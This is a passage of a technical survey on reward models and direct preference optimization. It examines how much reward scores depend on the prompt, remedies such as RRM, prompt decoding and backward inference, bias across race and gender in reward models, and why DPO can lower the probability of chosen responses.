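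Liu and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities. S measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other, and A measures differences unrelated to the prompt, such as length. In a simple version of their argument, the probability that a rater chooses the first response is σ(aS + bA). If A = S in every pair, this becomes σ((a + b)S), and the data determine only the sum a + b. A reward model that uses only A then fits as well as one that uses only S. Showing raters the same two responses under another prompt would separate a from b, because it would change S but not A.

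### Removing, swapping and altering the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models for mathematics depend on the question. The researchers tested two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.1. One Llama model scores the whole solution. The other three score each step, and the researchers used the last step's score. All four learned from correctness labels instead of preference pairs, but the overlap gap applies to them too. If each training solution has a label only for its own question, a score that depends only on the solution can fit every label.

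The researchers used the smaller Skywork model to score 32 solutions to each problem, altered the question in three ways, and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the question changed them least. Swapping it for the question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the original question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

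They then used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions, with the question intact, removed or swapped. The Skywork models scored solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama reward models scored solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Question swapped |
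|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, whole solution | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, step by step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the four models kept between 71 and 93 percent of the improvement from selection. The Skywork figures are imprecise because selection improved accuracy by only 2 or 3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, removing the question raised the smaller Skywork model's accuracy from 85.4 to 86.0 percent, a difference of three problems. The Llama figures are more informative because selection helped much more there.

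These results show that a reward model can recover most of the ranking from the solutions alone, but not that it makes no use of the question when given one. A written solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so a human reader could often reconstruct the question and find the errors.

Swapping the question tests more directly whether the model uses it. If a model ignored the question, the swap would change nothing, but it removed nearly all of the improvement from selection for three of the four models. Xu and colleagues take this sensitivity as further evidence that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem, but a perfect checker would behave in much the same way. It would have no reason to prefer any candidate, since none answered the new question, and accuracy would fall to the level without selection, as it nearly did for the two Llama models.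 The smaller Skywork model is more worrying because it kept about half its improvement, so it was still ranking solutions by their internal quality when all of them answered the wrong question.

The altered numbers have a similar interpretation. A solution that was correct for the original numbers is usually wrong for the new ones, so its score should change. The researchers tested how altering the numbers affected scores, but not how it affected selection.

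None of the three manipulations makes a different candidate the right answer, so they can't be used to test whether a reward model would change its ranking correctly. Testing this requires a set of candidates in which each one is best under some prompt.

### Tests in which the best answer depends on the prompt

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large dataset of this kind, Reasonable Preference Reversal. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two responses and two contexts, each making a different response better. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The added context is either a criterion, such as including verified nutritional facts, or a scenario, such as a student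 preparing for a business competition.

The full context x is the prompt plus this addition, so the same two outputs appear in two contexts with opposite preferences, and the double difference is positive by construction. A scorer that ignores the addition picks the same output both times and is right once, so its accuracy is 50 percent. Without the addition, the nine models the researchers tested scored between 49 and 52 percent. People who saw the addition agreed with the labels on 97 percent of a sample with criteria and 95 percent of a sample with scenarios.

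The models did much better with the context, so they were using it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral reached 86.7 percent when given criteria, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1 percent. Both fell to about 75 percent when given scenarios, where a model must infer what the user needs.

In these pairs, both responses are reasonable, so general quality gives little reason to prefer either. Pitis and colleagues also tested contexts that conflict with general quality. They took ordinary preference data from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to give higher ratings to bad responses. A model that followed it would disagree with most of the original labels. The Mistral reward model agreed with 77.6 percent of the labels without the instruction and still agreed with 64.8 percent with it. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction more often, but its agreement fell only to 39.3 percent.

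Preference reversals can also serve as training data. They provide real overlap because the model sees the same pair of responses in two contexts. The researchers trained the Mistral reward model further on about 34,000 examples, a mix of reversals and ordinary preferences. Its accuracy on new reversals rose to 98.5 percent with criteria and 96.2 percent with scenarios. On Multifaceted Bench, a separately made dataset in which preferences also depend on context, its accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.7 percent. When the model was instructed to prefer bad responses, its agreement with the Chatbot Arena labels fell to 51.8 percent, so it still often failed to reverse its preference.

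*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is a harder test that starts from 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four responses to each task, in styles that differed clearly in features such as formality, length and technical detail. The models then wrote a separate prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best of the four. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and is paired with a short, very formal response. Another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers and is paired with a long, casual response.

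Each response is correct for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three. A scorer that ignores the prompt picks the same response for all four, so it gets exactly 25 percent, the same as random guessing. In pairwise comparisons it gets 50 percent, because the response it prefers is correct for only one of the two prompts.

The best of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, picked the right response 49.27 percent of the time. It is a large language model that ranked all four responses at once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that scores each response separately, did almost as well, with 49.16 percent, and had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97 percent. Two language models trained with direct preference optimization reached 31.07 and 29.91 percent, not far above a scorer that ignores the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, did worse than guessing,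 with 20.02 percent, when it rated each response separately.

Zhou and Li also had language models paraphrase each prompt twice, and counted how often a reward model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings. The Skywork model did so 58 percent of the time and Qwen3-235B 16 percent. A reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency is good only when accuracy is also high.

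Some of the errors may come from the test itself. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and it can be debatable which style best suits a prompt. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand, but they compared only models, so it is unclear how close to 100 percent a careful person would score.

### Separating out the prompt-free part of a score

If part of a reward model's score depends only on the response, a developer might try to measure that part and reduce its influence. In 2025, Mao and colleagues proposed doing this by splitting the reward into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, then using the prompt-free part to decide which training examples to prioritize.

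A simple way to split the score s(x,y) is to take the prompt-free part t(y) as its average over all prompts and the prompt-related part as the remainder. In the table of prime numbers, "Yes" scores 2 and 1 under the two questions and "No" scores 0 and 3, so both have a prompt-free part of 1.5. Because these parts are equal, the preference under each question comes entirely from the prompt-related part.

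This calculation works because the data contain both answers under both questions. For "Paris" and "Lyon", it would need scores for these answers to "Is 7 prime?", which no rater ever compared. Suppose one reward model scores "Paris" 3 and "Lyon" 1 under every question, while another gives them these scores only under the question about the capital of France and scores them 0 elsewhere. Both models fit the original comparisons equally well, but the whole lead of 2 is prompt-free in the first, while only 0.02 of it is in the second if there are 100 prompts. The split describes a particular trained network, and networks that fit the same data can have different splits. It can help a developer find examples that a network ranks without using the prompt, but giving those examples less weight doesn't add data with the same answers under more prompts.

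*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also reweights training pairs, but it bases the weights on how the reward model reacts to superficial edits. It rewrites the preferred response to remove features such as elaborate formatting or stock phrases while keeping the content. If the edit greatly changes how far the preferred response outscores the rejected one, the pair gets less weight, down to a tenth of the normal amount. *DynaCF* recalculates the weights during training because the reward model's shortcuts change as it learns.

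On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to the better response, the method raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Reducing one kind of shortcut is useful, but the prompt stays the same throughout, so a reward model that judged the content of responses and ignored the question could pass all of these checks.

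### Adding responses from other prompts

RRM, the method that Liu, Xiong and colleagues propose, does change the prompt, and it needs no new human judgments. It takes an ordinary dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and shuffles it twice to match each prompt with the responses to two others. Each prompt then has six responses, two of its own and four from other prompts, which form fourteen pairs besides the original. RRM labels either of the prompt's own responses as better than any response from another prompt, even if raters rejected it in the original comparison. It labels two responses from other prompts as a tie.

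The new pairs supply overlap by comparing the same two answers under different prompts. Raters preferred "Paris" to "Lyon" as the capital of France, and the rule makes the two answers tie under "Is 7 prime?". If "Paris" leads by 2 under the original question, the double difference is 2 − 0 = 2, but a score that depends only on the response always gives 0. Pairs that match a prompt's own response with a response from another prompt can have a similar effect. If the shuffle gives the first prompt a response from the second, the second one from the third, and the third one from the first, the labels prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No score that ignores the prompt can fit that cycle.

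Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes two responses at once and predicts which is better. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. They also used the old and new reward models to label training data for a language model. The language model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.49 percent with RRM's labels and 33.46 percent with the old model's. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing responses with random ones from other prompts is effective.

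However, this overlap mostly concerns whether a response is on topic. Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs eliminate the effect of features unrelated to the prompt, but this doesn't follow for two responses that are both on topic. A reward model could score every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 100 plus a bonus for length. This would satisfy all the new labels, because on-topic responses would score higher than off-topic ones and off-topic responses would tie. It would still rank two on-topic responses by length alone. The gains on benchmarks suggest that real networks learn something better than this, although the labels don't guarantee it.

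Random pairing also rarely produces cases where a small change in the prompt reverses the ranking. A reward model would learn from it that neither "Paris" nor "Lyon" answers a question about prime numbers, but the training data would almost never show that "Lyon" becomes the better answer when the question asks for a French city on the Rhône.

Some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the data include both "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?". For the first question, the rule can rank the rejected "No" above a "Yes" taken from the second question, where raters had rejected it, even though "Yes" is the correct answer to the first. Such errors should be rare for long, specific responses and more likely for short answers and for refusals, which can suit many different requests.

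### Recovering the prompt from the response

Two methods from 2026 reward a response for containing enough information to identify its prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network, the decoder, to reproduce a numerical representation of the prompt from one of the response. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts, each with four responses by different authors or models. The four responses share the prompt's meaning but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the meaning.

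Let e(x,y) be the decoder's squared error for response y and prompt x. A small error means that the response is closely related to the prompt. The researchers then train the reward model r with an adjusted Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) + k[e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻)]),

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. In this loss, r + ke takes the place of the ordinary score s. If s fits the preferences best, training therefore moves r towards s − ke, which is the ordinary score minus a penalty for being unrelated to the prompt.

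The decoder alone does not measure preference. It correctly favored an original response over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7 percent of the time, but it favored the response raters preferred over the one they rejected only 48.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the decoder adds information that the preference labels lack. But because the decoder does not measure preference, the method also supplies no comparisons under a second prompt. It only penalizes unrelated answers, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward answers that are on topic but false.

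They compared their method with ordinary training and with their own version of RRM, using the same data and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| Prompt decoding | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

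With 2-billion-parameter models, the order of the two remedies reversed. RRM reached 75.51 percent overall, prompt decoding 74.54, and ordinary training 72.46. The comparison may also disadvantage RRM. It was designed for models that compare two responses directly, so Lu and colleagues had to adapt its ties to a model that scores one response at a time.

Both methods lowered accuracy on safety. A good response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which a decoder may rate as less related to the prompt than a dangerous answer. Lu and colleagues switched off their adjustment for about 7 percent of the training pairs to limit this problem. RRM's accuracy may have fallen further because of its labels. A refusal written for one harmful request often suits another, but RRM's rule labels it as the losing response there.

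A separate test shows how little the prompt can influence a reward model. The researchers had a language model write two long versions of a helpful response, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0 percent of the time, the same as guessing. With prompt decoding, the figure rose to 64.2 percent.

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) score responses without preference data. They give an ordinary language model only the response and have it infer the instruction that most likely produced it. The reward is the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one. If someone asks which animal symbolizes the United States and the answer is about pandas, the model may infer a question about China, which lowers the reward.

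Bayes' rule explains the appeal of this approach. The probability of a prompt given a response is

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y).

For responses to the same prompt, p(x) is constant, so ranking them by p(x|y) is the same as ranking them by p(y|x)/p(y). A response gets credit for being more likely under this prompt than in general, so a fluent but bland answer that is equally likely after any prompt gets none. Word overlap between the prompt and a single guess at it only roughly approximates p(x|y).

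Wang and colleagues tested 13 small language models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of four responses and guessing would score 25 percent. Backward inference averaged 34.5 percent. It did best on the part of the test that checks whether a response stays on topic, scoring 59.6 percent. It scored 27.9 percent on factual accuracy, 27.2 on mathematics and 23.3 on following precise instructions, all close to guessing. They report an average improvement of 79.6 percent over using the same models as direct judges, but those judges scored 17 to 21 percent, worse than guessing. On staying on topic, the advantage remained large for some mid-sized models, such as Qwen3-32B, which scored 76.3 percent with backward inference and 56.2 percent as a direct judge. The advantage nearly vanished for large commercial models such as GPT-4.1, which scored 75.0 and 73.4 percent.

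Backward inference worked as a training signal. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter language model during training, the larger model's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 percent. It rose to 63.5 percent when the smaller model judged responses directly.

Backward inference estimates which prompt a response fits, which preference data do not record. Like the decoder, it measures how closely a prompt and a response are related, not which of two related responses is better. "Yes" and "No" are equally uninformative about whether the question concerned 7 or 8, so the method cannot determine which answer is correct. Wang and colleagues left one-word answers out of their test for this reason, along with harmful requests, where the right response is to refuse.

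### Prompt changes that should not affect the ranking

A reward model can also depend too much on the prompt. If two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail, the same responses should rank in the same order under both, and the double difference should be zero. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) studies this with 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. In 1,737 pairs, the detail should make no difference, as in a request for cooking instructions. In 379, it should make a difference, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, it is reasonable either to use the detail or to ignore it.

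The researchers first took the prompts where the detail should not matter and used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the best models in RMGAP, to score identical responses under both versions. On average, a response scored 0.243 higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.236 higher when it described a man instead of a woman.

These averages combine an offset with a change in the ranking. Responses that a language model had written for the white version of the prompt gained 0.331 under that version, while responses written for the Black version gained 0.153, so the average double difference is 0.178. For gender it is 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.291. The gain common to all responses is an offset, which cancels when GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The double difference remains, and it means that the reward model favors responses written for the group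 named in the prompt. A language model can therefore earn higher rewards by treating the groups differently.

Demir and colleagues left the reward model as it was and changed how the language model learns from it. A natural approach is to penalize any difference between the average rewards that the language model earns under the two versions. Unfortunately, each average includes its own prompt's offset, so a difference might reveal nothing about the responses. Their preferred method compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. Let y be a response written for prompt x and y′ one written for its counterpart x′. A function τ swaps words such as "she" and "he", so that a response fits the other prompt. With E for the average over responses, the penalty is

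½(E[r(x,y)] − E[r(x,τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′,y′)] − E[r(x′,τ(y))])².

Both averages in each bracket come from the same prompt, so its offset cancels, just as in a double difference.

The researchers started with a language model whose fine-tuning examples contained no references to people, and trained it with GRPO. Ordinary GRPO made its responses more helpful but also made them differ more between groups of people. The resulting model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and three language models that judged written answers for equal treatment rated it lowest. Training with the penalty gave the highest ratings for equal treatment and similar helpfulness.

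A simpler alternative, which makes the language model's word-by-word predictions similar under both prompts, did well on yes-or-no decisions but much worse on written answers. The model's written answers to the two prompts started out similar but then diverged.

None of the methods fully prevented the differences from growing. Even with the preferred penalty, responses written for the group named in the prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher on average than responses written for the other group and then adapted. When the training data also included prompts where race or gender should matter, the researchers applied the penalty only to pairs where it should not. The language model still used race or gender where it was relevant.

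## Direct preference optimization and the levels it does not fix

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In tests on summarizing forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and preferred those of a model trained with PPO to the human-written ones about 57 percent of the time.

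DPO computes its scores from the language model's probabilities. These probabilities must add to one for each prompt, so the scores cannot have an arbitrary offset. But this constraint adds no information about how good a prompt's responses are. It also doesn't determine a second level, which is how high the compared responses score relative to responses that nobody compared.

### From a reward to a loss

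The derivation starts from the formula already given for the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Using this formula directly is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to x, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry model like any context offset. DPO then replaces π* with the model in training, π, and minimizes the average of

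−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the *implicit reward* β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the score. The partition function cancels only if both responses have the same prompt. If a pair contrasted two images for the same answer, two different partition functions would remain.

### A level set by convention

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends only on the context, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal language model. Their main theorem is that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one with the form β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

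To prove it, take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x). The result has the required form by the equation above, and it is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. Each class has only one such reward, because adding c(x) to it would make the probabilities sum to exp(c(x)/β), which equals one only if c(x) is zero.

The theorem proves that DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can, and that it gives up no optimal language model by dropping Z(x). It doesn't show that the reward it selects from each class has the right level. That reward satisfies

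Σᵧ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1

for every prompt, whatever the raters chose. The condition is a convention, like making a table of scores sum to zero.

Suppose β = 1 and there are two prompts, each with two possible outputs that the reference model gives half the time each. The true rewards are 2 and 1 for the first prompt's outputs, and 0 and −1 for the second's.

| Prompt | True rewards | log Z(x) | Optimal probabilities | Implicit rewards |
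|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 1 | 1.62 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.38 and −0.62 |
| Second | 0 and −1 | −0.38 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.38 and −0.62 |

The two-point difference between the prompts is entirely in log Z(x), so it disappears from the implicit rewards. A developer who kept the two outputs with the highest implicit rewards would keep those with true rewards of 2 and 0 and discard the one with a true reward of 1.

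The convention can also give equally good answers different scores. Suppose the better output still leads by 1. Its implicit reward is 0.07 if the reference model produces it 90 percent of the time, but 0.84 if the reference model produces it 10 percent of the time. Filtering by implicit reward would therefore tend to favor prompts whose good answers were unlikely before training.

In the HelpSteer experiments, explicit reward models learned levels that contained useful information about quality. Implicit rewards can contain much less of this information, because their average over the reference model's responses to a prompt always equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which measures how far training has moved the model.

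### Responses that nobody compared

With two possible outputs, the ratio of their probabilities determines both probabilities, because they sum to one. Real prompts have a vast number of possible outputs, and raters usually compare only two. Suppose again that β = 1, and that raters prefer A to B and never see C.

| Model | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (never compared) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
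| Reference | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| Trained model 1 | 0.585 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.313 |
| Trained model 2 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.313 |

Both trained models make A 2.7 times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But model 2 makes A far less likely than it was before training. Its probabilities for A and B are one eighth of model 1's, which lowers both implicit rewards by 2.08. The lost probability has to go to C. If there were many uncompared responses, the loss would not determine which of them gained.

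In the comparison graph, A and B form one component and C forms another, so this prompt has two free constants. Normalization removes one. The other is the level of A and B relative to C. Comparing A with C would determine that level, but not the context offset.

The DPO loss doesn't enforce the KL penalty from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it, either. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.09 for model 1 and 1.16 for model 2. Reinforcement learning with the penalty would sample C more often as C became more likely, so the penalty would counteract the increase.

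### Why chosen responses lose probability

The loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, but it doesn't cause this by itself. If a model had a separate adjustable score for every response, each DPO step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and the chosen response would always gain probability. Real networks compute all their scores from shared parameters, so an update that widens the gap between two responses' scores also changes the scores of other responses.

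In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name *likelihood displacement* to the fall in the chosen responses' probability. They produced it by first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers, then running DPO on one randomly chosen prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each answer was one token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. They averaged the largest fall from each of ten runs.

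Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. This was mostly harmless, because variants such as "yes" became more likely. Training OLMo-1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's own vector with a hidden vector computed from the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose tokens have two coordinates, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The direction is then (1, 1), and a step along it leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which lowers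 the loss, but its probability falls if "Yes" was initially more likely than "Never". Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which this example leaves out.

Razin and colleagues prove that the tokens whose vectors align best with this difference gain the most probability. When two answers have similar meanings, their shared meaning largely cancels out of the difference, so an answer with the opposite meaning can gain probability.

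For longer responses, they scored the similarity of the two responses in a pair using each response's hidden vectors, summed over its tokens. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with a different level of similarity in each set. The chosen responses' probabilities fell more when the two responses in each pair were more similar, and rose when they were least similar. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

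Longer responses can also lose probability to other responses in a second way. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their remaining tokens follow different text. Lowering the probability of a rejected token after that point raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely ones gain most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this pattern, in which probability concentrates on outputs the model already favored while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely.

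### When two refusals compete

A long response has a tiny probability, so a decline in that probability hardly matters. It becomes a problem if a whole class of similar responses declines too. Razin and colleagues tested this by training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge labeled refusals as better. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs.

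After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It also fell on new requests. The labels never ranked complying above refusing, but many pairs contained no compliant answer, so training on those pairs did nothing to keep refusals more likely than compliant answers.

Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the decline, as did adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Filtering increased refusals more. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and also links it to similarity between the responses in a pair.

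### What anchoring terms restore

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the loss, and call it *likelihood underdetermination*. Their argument rests on splitting the loss in two. For one pair, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first response, and d the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. The expected DPO loss is then

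−(p − ½)d + KL(½ ‖ σ(d)) + log 2,

where the KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(d). The first term favors the response that raters prefer. The KL term pulls d towards zero, and therefore pulls the ratio between the two probabilities towards its value in the reference model.

Both terms depend only on d, so lowering both implicit rewards by the same amount changes neither term. But the KL term doesn't use the raters' choices, so a developer can also apply it to unlabeled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if the KL term covers all possible responses and an optimum exists, every uncompared response has the same ratio of trained to reference probability. The ratio is higher for preferred responses and lower for rejected ones.

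In the example with A, B and C, the full KL term places C's implicit reward midway between the other two. If A's implicit reward still exceeded B's by 1, the probabilities would be 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, so model 2 would no longer be a solution.

Since no one can enumerate all responses, the practical method, PRO, treats all the unlabeled ones as a single combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses. In the version for preference pairs, this amounts to adding artificial ties between the labeled responses and the combined response. When responses are long, the combined response has a probability of almost exactly one before and after training, so its implicit reward is almost zero. The ties therefore keep the chosen response's implicit reward above roughly zero and the rejected one's below it.

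Guo and colleagues tested PRO on Pythia-6.9B with 170,000 preference pairs. With β at 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and won fewer comparisons, while PRO's length and win rate stayed roughly constant. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with β tuned for each method, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 percent on IFEval and 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2 and 18.4 for DPO. The two methods scored within 1 percentage point of each other on three other benchmarks.

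Other remedies constrain the pair's probabilities differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty meant to conserve the pair's total probability. In the example, this penalty would favor model 1. Cal-DPO (2024) adds squared penalties that pull log [π/π_ref] towards 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance from the reference model.

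Anchoring terms restore a level for the compared pair, but that level is also a convention. Raters judged the chosen response only against the rejected one, and both may be bad. These terms also don't recover the context offset. The prompt with true rewards of 2 and 1 produces the same preferences as the prompt with true rewards of 0 and −1, so all these methods would treat the two prompts identically.

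Fixing the pair's level may even make a model perform worse. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared four losses that depend only on the difference between two scores, including DPO, with four that push each score towards its own target, including Cal-DPO. They tuned each method separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first group won 19.0 to 21.5 percent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and the second group won 13.5 to 17.3 percent. The ordering was the same with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The two groups differed little on an easy summarization task or with a 3-billion-parameter model.

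Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that losses in the second group use part of the network's capacity to move both scores for a prompt, which leaves less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. But in Guo and colleagues' tests on Pythia, one of the four losses in that group clearly beat DPO. PRO's pairwise version works by adding ties, so it also depends only on score differences, and its success is compatible with both findings.

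### How well implicit rewards generalize

A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward ranks responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with explicit reward models, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52 percent of experiments on new pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90 percent on pairs from other datasets. Across five settings where the test data differed in distribution from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at most.

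The choice of reward for labeling pairs affected later training. Lin and colleagues gave a DPO-trained model two more rounds of DPO on newly labeled pairs. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent when an explicit reward model labeled the pairs, and to 11.1 percent when the implicit reward did.

The context offset cancels when both responses have the same prompt, as does the β log Z(x) term that DPO drops, so the offset cannot explain the gap in accuracy.

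One proposed explanation was that a DPO model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit reward model, even though the same language model could not produce any correct routes.

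Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to implicit rewards' greater dependence on wording. An explicit reward model scores the hidden vector for the whole response, which tends to reflect its meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so training that raises the reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning but different words, an effect closely related to likelihood displacement. In a small test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement to disagreement, using four wordings of each. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones got only about 2 percent right.

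They then trained both kinds on larger datasets, using six language models. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
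| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit reward models when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. They did 10 points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. The second result complicates the common view that DPO generalizes worse to new data than methods with an explicit reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reflects that view, rating DPO's generalization as weak and that of explicit-reward methods as strong.

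*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason why DPO may need more data. A language model's probabilities must sum to one at every token, so there is a separate partition function after each possible first token. Two responses to the same prompt often start with different tokens, and then these partition functions do not cancel. The model has to include them in the first token's probability, even if the reward for that token is simple. In the paper's constructed case, that reward depends on only k of d features. An explicit reward model can learn it from a number of examples proportional to k log d, while DPO needs a number proportional to d. The comparison treats rewards that differ by a constant as equal, so the disadvantage comes from normalization within a prompt, and supplying the missing offset would not remove it.

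## Vision-language models that learn preferences without the image

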